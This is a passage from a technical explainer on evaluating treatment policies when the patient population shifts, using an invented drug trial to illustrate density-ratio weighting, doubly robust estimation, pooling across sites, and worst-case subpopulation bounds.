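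Age matters here because it is an effect modifier. Suppose instead that the new drug succeeded in 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, and the other drug in 60% and 30%. Both drugs would do worse in an older population, but the new drug would be ahead by 20 points in any mix of ages. When each policy gives every patient the same drug, a change in the patient mix can reverse the policies' order only if it changes the distribution of an effect modifier.

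Personalised policies need more care, because they can also differ in whom they treat. Suppose a drug adds 10 points for everyone, and one policy gives it only to younger patients while another gives it only to older ones. The policy that treats the larger group is better, even though age doesn't modify the effect.

The effect here is a difference, so the average effect can depend on the mix of patients even when the ratio is the same for everyone. For example, a drug that multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.5 adds 30 percentage points for patients who start at 60% and 10 points for those who start at 20%.

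### Weighting by the density ratio

The importance weight corrects for the change of policy, and the density ratio corrects for the change of patients. Multiplying them corrects for both:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ d(Zᵢ) × wᵢ × Yᵢ.

The combined weight for patients on the new drug is 0.5 × 2 = 1 if they are younger and 3 × 4 = 12 if they are older. There were 320 successes among the younger patients and 15 among the older ones, so the weighted total is 320 × 1 + 15 × 12 = 500 and the estimate is 500 / 1,000 = 0.50.

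The correction costs precision, because a quarter of the older patients, 50 people, now carry 60% of the total weight. The effective sample size falls from 417 to 132, and the standard error rises from 0.032 to 0.047. The cost grows with the distance between the two populations:

| Older share in the new population | Combined weights (younger, older) | Value of the new drug | Value of the standard drug | Effective sample size | Standard error, new drug |
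|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the trial) | 2, 4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 417 | 0.032 |
| 40% | 1.5, 8 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 244 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 1.25, 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 178 | 0.041 |
| 60% | 1, 12 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 132 | 0.047 |
| 80% | 0.5, 16 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 78 | 0.061 |

The trial had few older patients and seldom gave them the new drug, and these two shortages multiply.

### Estimating the ratio

In a randomised trial, the investigators know the importance weights but must estimate the density ratio, which requires information on the new population. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) describes the usual requirement as a representative sample of the new patients with their baseline characteristics, and sometimes also their outcomes without the treatment. The sample does not need to include anyone who has received the treatment.

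With two age groups, the analyst can simply count. With many variables, most combinations are too rare to count, and the analyst fits a model instead. One approach is to put the two sets of contexts together and train a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict which set a patient came from. By Bayes' theorem,

d(z) = [P(new | z) / P(trial | z)] × (n / N),

where n is the number of trial patients and N the number of new ones. Suppose the hospital supplies 500 contexts, 300 of them from older patients. The combined data then contain 200 older trial patients and 300 older hospital patients, so the odds that an older patient comes from the hospital are 1.5. Multiplying by 1,000/500 gives 3.

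If the trial recruited from the new population itself, the ratio for a patient is the overall probability of entering the trial divided by the probability for patients with the same characteristics (Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel, 2021, *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias*). Say a region has 4,000 younger and 6,000 older patients, and 800 of the younger and 200 of the older ones enrol. The overall entry rate is 10%. It is 20% for younger patients, which gives a ratio of 0.5, and 3.3% for older ones, which gives 3. Patients who rarely enter trials therefore get large weights. Hatt and colleagues give the example of women, who are heavily under-represented in HIV trials. Because low entry rates make the estimate unstable, they divide by the sum of the ratios, as in the self-normalised estimator.

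A third option avoids modelling either population. The analyst chooses the function d̂ that minimises

½ × (average of d̂² over trial patients) − (average of d̂ over new patients).

Apart from a constant, this is half the average squared distance between d̂ and the true ratio, which the analyst never observes.

To estimate a policy's value, the model has to include every variable that affects outcomes under the policy and differs between the populations. Including a variable that differs but has no effect on outcomes only adds noise. Suppose half of the trial patients enrolled in winter, but only 10% of the hospital's sample came from winter. Including the season would multiply the weights by 0.2 for winter patients and 1.8 for the others, cutting the effective sample size from 132 to 80 with no reduction in bias. Degtiar and Rose add that variables that completely separate the two populations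 must be left out. If the trial took place in teaching hospitals and the new site is a community clinic, a variable for the type of hospital would identify which population each patient came from, and no ratio would exist.

### The doubly robust estimator under covariate shift

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, combine the density ratio with an outcome model m(z, t):

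V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₜ π(t | Z′ⱼ) m(Z′ⱼ, t) + (1/n) Σᵢ d̂(Zᵢ) × wᵢ × [Yᵢ − m(Zᵢ, Tᵢ)].

The first sum applies the direct method to the N contexts Z′ from the new population. The second sums over the trial's records to correct the model's errors, weighting each record so that the trial patients resemble the new ones.

The estimator is consistent, meaning that it settles on the true value as both samples grow, under either of two conditions: the product of the density ratio and the importance weight is right, or the outcome model is right. In the example, a wrong outcome model might leave out age and predict the raw success rate of 0.744 for everyone, and a wrong density ratio might be 1 for everyone, as if the populations were the same:

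| Outcome model | Density ratio | Direct method | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Right | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Leaves out age | Right | 0.74 | −0.24 | 0.50 |
| Exact | 1 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Leaves out age | 1 for everyone | 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.70 |

With known treatment probabilities, the bias is the average over the trial population, under the target policy, of (d̂ − d) × (E[Y | z, t] − m). If the estimated ratio for older patients were 2.5 instead of 3 and the model predicted 35% for them instead of 30%, the bias would be 0.2 × (−0.5) × (−0.05) = 0.005. Because the two errors are multiplied, the estimate can still be accurate when both models are somewhat wrong or converge slowly. Kato, Uehara and Yasui fit the models by cross-fitting, splitting both samples into parts.

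Randomisation guarantees less when the patient population changes. Kato, Uehara and Yasui point out that knowing the treatment probabilities is no longer enough to make the estimator consistent, because the density ratio still has to be estimated.

The lowest variance that a well-behaved method can reach in large samples is

Var = E[d² w² s²] / n + Var_Q[v(Z)] / N,

where s² is the variance of the outcome given context and treatment. For the new drug this is 1.576/n + 0.06/N. With 1,000 trial patients and 1,000 hospital contexts, the standard error is 0.040. With only 100 contexts it is 0.047, so a modest sample from the hospital goes a long way, and after that only more trial outcomes help much.

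Knowing the treatment probabilities does not lower this limit. With 1,000 hospital contexts, weighting by the known probabilities gives a standard error of 0.047, compared with 0.040 for weighting by estimated ones. If 60 older patients happened to get the new drug instead of the expected 50, the estimated probability would be 0.30 instead of 0.25, and their weights would shrink to compensate. Kato, Uehara and Yasui caution that the advantage of estimated probabilities needs stronger smoothness conditions, which real data may violate.

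The pass rule uses the gain, which is estimated at −0.04 for the hospital, with a standard error of 0.048 and a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.05. With a margin of zero, the policy passed in the trial's own population but fails at the hospital. The interval includes zero, so the data don't prove that the new drug would be worse at the hospital.

To test the estimator, the team turned public classification data into logged decisions, as Dudík, Langford and Li had done. For each test they drew 800 records and assigned them to the old or the new population with probabilities that depended on their features, with about 70% in the old one. The logging rule mixed a trained classifier's choices with random ones, and the methods had to estimate its probabilities. Over 20 repeats, the root mean squared errors, on a scale where the policy's value lies between 0 and 1, were:

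| Data set | Classifier's share of the logging rule | Doubly robust | Weighting | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 70% | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Vehicle | 40% | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Vehicle | 0% | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| SatImage | 70% | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| SatImage | 40% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| SatImage | 0% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The doubly robust estimator was the most reliable, since it never failed as badly as the others, but on SatImage weighting beat it every time. A second version of weighting, which estimated the ratio differently, had errors above 1 throughout. The smallest error in the table is 0.14, larger than the gain of 0.12 in the trial. These tests used about 560 logged records and unknown logging probabilities, so a large trial should do better. They still give reason to distrust a correction that depends on several fitted models and a small sample.

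### When the new site shares only averages

Privacy rules often prevent a hospital from sharing individual records, but it may be able to publish its patients' average age or the share with diabetes. Chu, Lu and Yang (2022), in *Targeted Optimal Treatment Regime Learning Using Summary Statistics*, use such figures to reweight the trial patients. Each patient gets a weight cᵢ, and the weights must add up to 1 and reproduce the hospital's averages. Many sets of weights do this, so the analyst picks the set closest to equal weighting. One version, entropy balancing, minimises Σ n cᵢ ln(n cᵢ), where n is the number of trial patients. The doubly robust formula then averages over trial patients using these weights instead of equal ones.

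In the example, the hospital reports that 60% of its patients are older. The solution gives each older trial patient a weight of 3/1,000 and each younger one 0.5/1,000, which are the density ratios divided by n. This case is easy because the average of a single yes-or-no variable describes its whole distribution. If the hospital also reports that 30% of its patients have kidney disease, the share who are both older and have kidney disease could still be anywhere from 0% to 30%. If the new drug harms only that group, matching the averages may not be enough.

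Entropy balancing recovers the true density ratio if membership of the new population follows a logistic regression on the variables whose averages the analyst matched. Otherwise the estimate applies to what Chu and colleagues call a pseudo population, which matches the hospital on the reported figures but may differ from it in other ways. In their two simulations of this kind, the best policy's value was 8.00 in the true population and 7.99 in the pseudo population, and 95% intervals contained the true value in about 95% to 96% of runs. Empirical likelihood, which measures closeness to equal weights differently, gave pseudo populations with values of 8.14 and 8.16, and its intervals contained the true value in as few as 83% of runs. Chu and colleagues suggest that entropy balancing did well because a logistic regression happened to approximate the shift closely, so it may do worse with other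 shifts.

They also applied the method to sepsis. In place of a trial, they used 1,000 intensive-care patients from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. The new population was 10,746 patients at one Boston hospital. The treatment was either a vasopressor or other care, such as fluids, and the outcome was how close the patient's fluid balance stayed to zero. They reweighted the eICU patients to match the Boston patients' averages on seven variables, including age, weight and white blood cell count, and learned a treatment rule from the reweighted data.

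| How the rule was learned | Estimated value in Boston (higher is better) | Agreement with the best rule for Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boston's own records | −1,674 | — |
| eICU with entropy balancing | −1,752 | 80% |
| eICU with empirical likelihood | −1,774 | 76% |
| eICU unweighted | −1,945 | 31% |

The gain from reweighting is large given that none of the seven averages differed by more than about 0.3 standard deviations between the two databases. The learned rule may have been very sensitive to small changes in the data. Doctors chose the treatments in both databases rather than assigning them at random. The test also measures how well a learned rule transfers, not how accurately the method estimates the value of a given policy.

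### A cautious outcome model for poorly covered cases

When the combined weights are very large, the analyst may prefer to rely on an outcome model, but the model is also weakest where the trial has few patients. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* proposes a model that returns to a default prediction in such cases. Its prediction for context z and treatment t is

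[W × a × (fit to the data) + b × (default)] / (W × a + b),

where W is how common that context and treatment were in the logged data, divided by how common they would be under the new policy in the new population. It is the inverse of the combined weight. The constants a and b reflect how much confidence the fit and the default deserve. If a is five times b, the fit counts for 83% of the prediction for younger patients on the new drug, where W is 1, and for 29% for older ones, where W is 1/12. Where the data contain nothing, W is 0 and the prediction is the default alone. The bound on the method's error contains the error of the default, so a poor default gives a poor estimate. A hospital that wants to be cautious could set it to a low success rate for an unproven drug.

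The method's developers compared two versions of it with standard estimators in 1,260 combinations of data set, logging rule, target policy and change in contexts. One version accounts for both the policy and the change in contexts, and the other accounts only for the policy. When the true ratios were known, one of the two versions was best in 78% of the combinations, the version with the context correction in 607 and the other in 372. When the ratios had to be estimated by logistic regression, one of the two was best in 68%, but the version with the context correction was best in only 161 combinations and the other in 690. The developers attribute this reversal to ratios that are hard to estimate and make training unstable. Each version was a family of three estimators, and the comparison used whichever of the three turned out to perform best, which an analyst could not know in advance.

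A density ratio is therefore worth using when the change in patients is large and a few well-measured variables describe it, as in the worked example. When there are many variables and the change is small, noise in the estimated ratio can cause more error than leaving the change uncorrected.

### Pooling data from several sites

The second hospital and others may have their own records. The simplest way to pool them is to weight each record using its own site's treatment probabilities and average the weighted outcomes. This estimates the value for a mixture of all the sites' patients. If the second hospital ran a trial as large as the original one, the pooled estimate for the new drug would be 0.60, which is wrong for both hospitals because their separate values are 0.70 and 0.50.

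*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* proposes an estimator, COPE, that adjusts for each site's patients and logging rule. The weight for a record is π(t | z) / p̄(t | z), where

p̄(t | z) = Σₖ (nₖ / n_total) × [Pₖ(z) / Q(z)] × μₖ(t | z).

Here Pₖ is the patient mix at site k, μₖ is that site's logging rule, and Q is the patient mix at the hospital in question. Suppose the hospital randomises 200 of its own patients with equal chances of each drug. For older patients given the new drug, whether in the trial or at the hospital, p̄ is 0.153 and the weight is 6.5. Adding the local patients more than doubles the effective sample size, from 132 with the reweighted trial alone to 275, because 60 of the 100 who get the new drug are older. The hospital's data alone would give 100.

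If the hospital has never used the new drug, the outcomes can come from another site that gave it to similar patients. COPE also allows for outcomes that differ between sites by adding a model of each site's outcomes, as in doubly robust estimation. The estimate is unbiased if the model gets the differences between sites right, even if it gets the overall level wrong. But a hospital that has never used the drug has no records from which to estimate that difference. If outcomes on the drug are 0.10 worse there and the model assumes no difference, the estimate is 0.10 too high.

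The developers tested COPE on the KuaiRec data set of video viewing. They created ten sites with 100 records each, and pooled the target site with the three whose average outcomes were most similar. COPE's error stayed low even when 80% of the videos were new to the target site. When the target site had only one record per video, COPE's mean squared error was about one-seventh that of the best alternative. But the simulated sites differed only in which users they had and how they chose videos, and a given user's expected response to a video was the same everywhere. The test therefore did not cover the hardest part of pooling hospitals, which is that similar patients may respond differently to the same treatment. Grouping sites by average outcome also has a drawback in medicine, since two hospitals can have different averages only because one has older patients.

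### Groups that the data leave out

**No weighting method can correct for a group that is absent from the data.** The density ratio divides by the group's share of the old population, which is zero. If the trial had enrolled only younger patients, a self-normalised estimate for the second hospital would be 0.80 for the new drug and 0.60 for the standard one, whatever the true values for older patients. The standard error would not reflect this mistake.

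If the analyst knows both patient mixes, the average density ratio over the trial's patients can reveal that the trial misses part of the new population. This average equals the share of the new population that the trial covers, so it would be 0.4 rather than 1 if the trial covered only 40%. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this shortfall, and a smooth model of trial entry can hide it too. If a trial enrolled no one over 85, a logistic regression would give large weights to patients in their early eighties, who would then stand in for those in their nineties.

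*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) describes an extreme case. If outcomes depend on the date, no density ratio exists because past data contain no records from next year. The analyst also cannot sample next year's contexts.

Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, shows that measuring more variables does not help when a study leaves out some kinds of people in the target population. In an experiment in northern Uganda, young adults who received cash grants did 337 more hours of vocational training than those who did not. Reweighting the participants by characteristics such as age, sex, education and assets to match the rest of the region lowered the estimate to 207 hours and raised its standard error from 16 to 68. But everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant and passed a screening, so even a perfect measure of motivation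 would not have shown how a grant affects people who would never apply.

One response is to drop the uncovered patients and report an estimate for the rest. That is legitimate, but it answers a question about a different population, and the hospital still has to decide how to treat the patients it left out. Huang instead keeps the whole population and asks how large the error could be, which depends on the size of the missing group and on how differently it responds. For a policy's value, the error is

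(missing share) × (value among covered patients − value among missing patients).

Suppose 10% of the second hospital's patients have a condition that excluded them from the trial, and the new drug has a value of 0.50 among the others. Even with unlimited trial data, its value for the whole hospital could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, and its gain over the standard drug anywhere from −0.14 to 0.06. An outcome model can give a single estimate within each range by assuming that the excluded patients respond like the others, but only outcomes from patients with the condition can narrow the ranges.

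## Worst-case estimates when the future patients are unknown

Correcting for a known change in patients requires some data on the new population, even if only a few averages. Sometimes no such data are available, because a health agency may recommend the new drug to hospitals it has never surveyed, or a hospital's patients may change in the years after an evaluation. An analyst can still set a limit on how much the patient mix might change and calculate the policy's lowest value within that limit. Like the correction for a known change, this calculation assumes that outcomes for a given context and treatment stay the same.

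### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Choose a fraction a between 0 and 1, and consider every subpopulation that makes up at least that fraction of the trial's patients. A mix of contexts Q qualifies if

P(z) = b × Q(z) + (1 − b) × Q′(z) for every z, with b ≥ a,

where Q′ is the mix among the remaining patients. Because Q′ cannot be negative, this puts a limit on the density ratio: Q(z) / P(z) is at most 1/a. With a = 0.5, for example, no kind of patient can be more than twice as common as in the trial. These mixes form the uncertainty set, and the worst-case value is the lowest value that the policy has in any of them:

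W_a(π) = min over Q of Σ_z Q(z) × v(z).

The mix that gives the minimum assigns the largest possible weight, 1/a, to the fraction a of trial patients with the lowest v(z), and zero to everyone else. W_a is therefore the average of v(z) over that fraction. Financial analysts call this kind of average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

In the invented trial, the half of patients who do worst on the new drug consists of all 200 older patients and 300 of the younger ones, so the drug's worst-case value is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.60.

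| Fraction a | Older share in the worst mix | New drug | Standard drug | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trial's own mix) | 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.675 | 0.575 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The new drug is ahead in every mix the set allows when a is above 0.4. At 0.4, the two drugs tie in the worst case. The second hospital, with 60% older patients, is in the set only when a is 1/3 or less.

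Both drugs do worst in the same mix here, so the gain in that mix is the difference between their worst-case values. In general, two drugs can do worst in different mixes. Suppose a third drug works for 50% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. At a = 0.5, its worst-case value is 0.50, in a population with no older patients, while the new drug's is 0.60. But in a population with 40% older patients, the third drug would have a value of 0.62 and the new drug 0.60. For a pass rule, the analyst should therefore take the worst case of the gain g(z) itself. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) likewise defines its measure as the worst average treatment effect in any subpopulation of a given size.

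### A formula with one unknown

Searching over all patient mixes is impractical when the context has many variables. An equivalent formula, known as the dual, needs a search over only one number, h:

W_a(π) = max over h of { h − (1/a) × E[(h − v(Z))₊] },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the average is over the trial's patients. The reason is short. For any mix Q in the set and any h,

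Σ_z Q(z) v(z) ≥ h − E_Q[(h − v(Z))₊] ≥ h − (1/a) × E_P[(h − v(Z))₊].

The first step leaves out patients whose value is above h, and the second uses the limit of 1/a on the density ratio. Every h therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's value in all the mixes. The highest of these bounds is exactly the worst-case value, and it occurs when h is the value of v(z) at the edge of the worst-off fraction. For the new drug at a = 0.5, the bound is 0.54 at h = 0.70, 0.80 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.60 at h = 0.80, and 0.50 at h = 0.90.

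The direction of the formula matters. Equation 8b in the 2021 paper by Singh and colleagues has the upper-tail form,

min over h of { h + (1/a) × E[(v(Z) − h)₊] },

which averages over the patients with the highest values. That suits a loss, such as a death rate, where high is bad. For a success rate it returns the best case, which for the new drug at a = 0.5 is 0.80. An analyst who has software for the upper-tail form can apply it to the failure rate instead. The worst-case failure rate is 0.40, which gives the correct value of 0.60.

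### Averages within a context, and individual outcomes

The formula uses v(z), the average outcome of patients with the same context. Using individual outcomes instead would allow for a fall in the drug's success rate at a given age. If all 1,000 trial patients had received the new drug, it would have failed in 300. The lowest half of the individual outcomes would be those 300 failures and 200 successes, which average 0.40, compared with 0.60 when using v(z). *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) draws the same distinction for prediction errors, where only the tail of the averages gives the worst subpopulation.

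The mistake is worse with importance-weighted outcomes. In the actual trial, 665 of the 1,000 weighted outcomes are zero, mostly because those patients got the standard drug, so the average of the lowest half would be 0 however well the new drug worked.

A policymaker might instead want to know about the individuals who lose most from a treatment. Nobody observes the same person with and without the treatment, so the data cannot identify their losses exactly, but *Welfare at Risk* (2025) derives bounds for them. The worst-case subpopulation value, by contrast, needs only averages by context, which a randomised trial can estimate.

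### Limiting which characteristics may change

The worst case depends on which characteristics the analyst allows to shift. In the earlier example, frail younger patients are 16% of the trial and have a 40% success rate on the new drug, against 90% for other younger patients. If the trial had recorded frailty and any combination of age and frailty could become twice as common, the worst-case half of the trial would contain all the older patients, all the frail younger ones and some of the other younger patients, and the worst-case value would be 0.50. If only the age distribution could shift, frail patients would remain one in five of the younger group and the worst-case value would be 0.60.

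Singh and colleagues built this choice into a method called RISe (Robustness with Intersection Sets), which combines two older approaches. One allows the distribution of all the variables to change, up to a set limit. The other uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which an expert marks the variables that could differ between places, and lets those variables change by any amount. RISe also has an expert mark the variables, but limits how much they can change.

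In their example, arrows run from age to drug, from age to outcome and from drug to outcome. An extra node for the environment points only at age, because hospitals differ in their patients' ages but a drug has the same effect on patients of a given age at every hospital. If the graph has no hidden common causes, and the marked variables have no causes within it, the worst case reduces to the minimum defined above, taken over the marked variables alone. The last condition excludes some plausible shifts. For instance, age affects kidney disease, so a change in the rate of kidney disease at a given age would need a limit on a conditional distribution, which they leave to later work.

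The method multiplies each outcome by its importance weight, then estimates the average weighted outcome for each value of the marked variables. This is simple with two age groups, but few patients share the same exact age or laboratory values. The method therefore assumes that the average changes smoothly as the marked variables change, and uses this assumption to compute a bound on the worst case. The analyst has to supply a constant for how fast the average can change. The published settings were 1 in one test and 0.01 in another.

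#### The synthetic test

The first test used simulated patients with two characteristics, two treatments and a continuous outcome. The team drew 2,000 records under one treatment rule, then estimated the value of another rule in populations where the distribution of one characteristic had shifted by increasing amounts. Samples of 20,000 patients from each new population gave the true values. The team compared RISe with the plain average of the outcomes, importance weighting, and a method that lets every variable shift, including outcomes. The limit was 0.8 throughout.

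The plain average did well when the new population was close to the old one. RISe had the lowest error for moderate shifts, but the method with the wider set beat it at large shifts. RISe's limit was fixed at 0.8, which explains why it would fail there. If that limit is the fraction a, RISe's set lets no kind of patient become more than 1.25 times as common, and the guarantee doesn't apply beyond that. In the invented trial, such a set covers hospitals where up to 25% of patients are older. For the second hospital, it would give the new drug 0.675 when the true value is 0.50. A set of the same size that also lets outcomes change would give 0.625, which is closer only because the wider set makes every estimate more pessimistic.

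The meaning of the 0.8 is unclear. The paper defines the limit as the logarithm of the largest density ratio, but its formula uses the number as a fraction. If 0.8 is a logarithm, it would allow ratios up to 2.2, equivalent to a = 0.45, and the new drug's worst case would be 0.58 instead of 0.675.

#### The warfarin test

The second test used the public warfarin records of 5,528 patients. These records include each patient's correct dose, so the team could score any dosing policy's decisions as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They learned a policy by linear regression on one part of the data. They then evaluated it on another part, from which they removed more and more of the patients with a recorded race. The policy was less accurate for patients whose race was unknown, so its value fell as their share grew.

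RISe had a lower mean squared error than importance weighting and the method with the wider set. The wider-set method's error was about 0.7, so it missed the true value by roughly 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain average's error was about 0.1, so it missed by roughly 0.32.

This is good evidence that a set covering every variable can be too wide to be useful, but weaker evidence that RISe works as a safeguard. The researchers shifted only race and set the method to guard against a shift in race, whereas a hospital would have to guess which variables will shift. They also scored the methods by squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. A worst-case estimate should be below the true value, so a better test would count how often it was.

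### Estimating the worst-case gain

Jeong and Namkoong provide an estimator with a valid confidence interval. It works by cross-fitting, in their experiments with three parts. On two of the parts, the analyst fits an outcome model m(z, t) for each treatment and, if the treatment probabilities are unknown, a model of those too. The difference between the two predicted outcomes is the predicted gain ĝ(z). The analyst also estimates the cut-off below which the worst-off fraction a of predicted gains lie. The remaining part of the data then gives

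Ĝ_a = max over h of { h − (1/a) × average of (h − ĝ(Zᵢ))₊ } + average of d̂(Zᵢ) × Rᵢ.

d̂(Zᵢ) is 1/a for patients below the cut-off and 0 for everyone else. Rᵢ is the model's error for patient i, Yᵢ − m(Zᵢ, Tᵢ), divided by the probability of the treatment the patient got, with the sign reversed for patients on the standard drug. This is the doubly robust estimator for a known change in patients, except that the density ratio d̂ is estimated from the data. When a = 1, it is the ordinary doubly robust estimate of the gain.

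The analyst has to find the worst-off group with a model, which is difficult. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), which applies the same approach to prediction models, notes that ordinary methods for estimating tail risk assume that the analyst can observe the quantity in question. Here that quantity is the average gain for a context, which nobody observes, so the estimator is not doubly robust. For example, an outcome model that leaves out age cannot identify older patients as the worst-off group, and knowing the treatment probabilities does not fix this. The estimate can also rise when *a* gets smaller, although the true worst case never does.

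The proof that the interval is valid requires the gain to vary continuously around the cut-off, which two age groups cannot do. For the invented trial, a direct calculation from the two groups' success rates and shares gives the standard errors instead:

| Fraction a | Worst-case gain | Standard error | 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 390 |
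| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 600 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.13 | 1,630 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.037 | −0.03 to 0.11 | 5,400 |

The last column uses Jeong and Namkoong's rule for planning a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a worst-case gain of ε, with a 5% chance of a false positive, a trial needs about 6.2σ²/ε² patients, where σ² is the estimator's variance multiplied by the sample size. Detecting the gain in the worst half takes 14 times as many patients as detecting the average gain. The gain is a third as large, which multiplies the requirement by nine, and the larger variance multiplies it by another 1.6. With the trial's 1,000 patients and a margin of zero, the new drug passes for fractions down to about 0.6, although its true gain is positive down to 0.4.

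*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on AI agents, proves for tail averages in general that estimating one can take about 1/a times as many observations as estimating the mean, and that no method avoids this in the worst case. The estimate also depends on how the trial treated the worst-off patients, since only 50 older patients got the new drug and the worst-case mix gives them the most weight. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect when learning a policy. Its error bound grows with a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy's choices under the worst-case patient mix.

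#### A numerical slip

Jeong and Namkoong illustrate their measure with an effect that should be negative, such as a reduction in deaths. Across patients it follows a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. They state that the worst-case effect for a = 0.9 is 0.184. Their own formula gives

−0.1 + φ(1.28) / 0.9 = −0.1 + 0.1755 / 0.9 = 0.095,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Their point survives, since 0.095 is still positive. A treatment that helps on average does harm on average once the tenth of patients who benefit most drop out.

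#### Medicaid and doctor visits

Their main example uses 82,993 observations from American survey data collected in 2009 to estimate whether enrolling in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, makes a visit to the doctor in the previous two weeks more likely. The average effect was positive and significant at the 99% level, but the effect was not significant for the worst-off 80% of the sample. An analyst in 2009 would therefore have had reason to doubt that the finding would last.

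In later surveys, up to 2018, the average effect was indeed not significant. Over that period, the shares of Hispanic people and recent immigrants, who had larger effects, fell, while the shares of citizens and highly educated people rose. The example has two weaknesses. People chose whether to enrol, so the estimates rely on 396 background variables to account for the common causes of enrolment and the outcome. Medicaid's effect on similar people may also have changed over the decade, which the method assumes did not happen.

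An experiment on the wording of survey questions gave the opposite result. Between 1986 and 2010, interviewers asked 20,783 Americans whether the government spends too much on "welfare" or, for other respondents, on "assistance to the poor". People objected more often to "welfare", and the effect of the wording stayed significant in the worst-off 20% of respondents. The estimates for the worst-off groups were also stable across three kinds of outcome model, while the predicted effects for particular kinds of people varied by a factor of up to 25.

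### How large a change to guard against

The fraction a can be chosen from a range of plausible patient mixes, but not from the trial's outcomes, because it describes the future. Suppose the agency expects between 10% and 45% of its hospitals' patients to be older. Older patients could then be up to 0.45/0.2 = 2.25 times as common as in the trial, and younger ones up to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times. The larger ratio sets the limit, so a is 1/2.25 = 0.44, and the worst-case gain is 0.02.

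Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, suggest getting such ranges from summary statistics on the hospitals where the policy might be used. In their example, the data are half young and half old, and a fraction of 0.8 is meant to protect against an old share as low as 40%. It actually protects down to 37.5%, because young patients can become at most 1.25 times as common, or 62.5% of the population.

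Using one limit for all groups works badly when a group is rare in the trial. If people over 85 are 1% of the trial and might be 5% of a future hospital's patients, the ratio is 5, so a has to be 0.2. The set then also contains a hospital with nobody under 65, which the agency doesn't expect. A separate limit for each group would avoid this but requires knowing more about the future patients. Neither kind of limit covers people the trial left out entirely.

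Jeong and Namkoong recommend a smaller fraction when the study population is unrepresentative, and suggest basing it on the size of a group that worries the analyst. A result that holds at a = 0.2 holds for every group that makes up at least a fifth of the trial, including groups nobody thought to define. They also suggest calculating the worst case for a range of fractions and reporting the fraction at which the gain reaches zero, which is 0.4 in the invented trial. The analyst then doesn't have to commit to one fraction, and readers can judge the reported fraction against the hospitals they know. If a single fraction decides whether the policy passes, the team should fix it before seeing the results, as with the margin.

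*Nonparametric inference for sublevel-set probabilities of conditional average treatment effect functions* (2026) gives another curve to report, the share of patients whose expected gain is below each threshold. In the invented trial, 20% of patients have an expected gain below zero. The 2024 work on prediction models instead treats the fraction as random. If fractions of 1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the new drug's two worst-case values average 0.65.

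#### The smallest change that reverses a finding

Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, looks for the smallest change in the patient mix that would overturn the result. Change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_z Q(z) × ln(Q(z) / P(z)), which is zero when two mixes are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The closest mix that cancels the gain has a density ratio proportional to exp(−λ × g(z)), with λ chosen to make the average gain zero. In the invented trial, λ is 3.47. The share of younger patients falls to 0.625 times its old value and the share of older patients rises to 2.5 times its old value, so each group makes up half of the population. This mix has a divergence of 0.22 from the trial's.

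Any hospital whose divergence from the trial is below 0.22 is certain to keep a positive gain. A hospital with 40% older patients passes this test with a divergence of 0.10, while the second hospital, at 0.38, does not. But failing the test doesn't prove that the gain disappears. A hospital with only younger patients also has a divergence of 0.22, and the new drug does best there.

Spini applied the measure to a 2008 lottery in Oregon that let some uninsured adults on low incomes enrol in Medicaid. Winning reduced the chance of having out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points. The smallest change in patients that would cancel this effect had a divergence of 0.327, measured on six yes-or-no characteristics such as being over 50 or smoking. Spini used census data to estimate the divergence between the lottery's participants and similar people in each state, and it was below 0.327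 in 24 states. These estimates leave out smoking, which the census doesn't record. If smoking added as much divergence as the other five characteristics together, only Oregon, Colorado and Washington would still be below 0.327.

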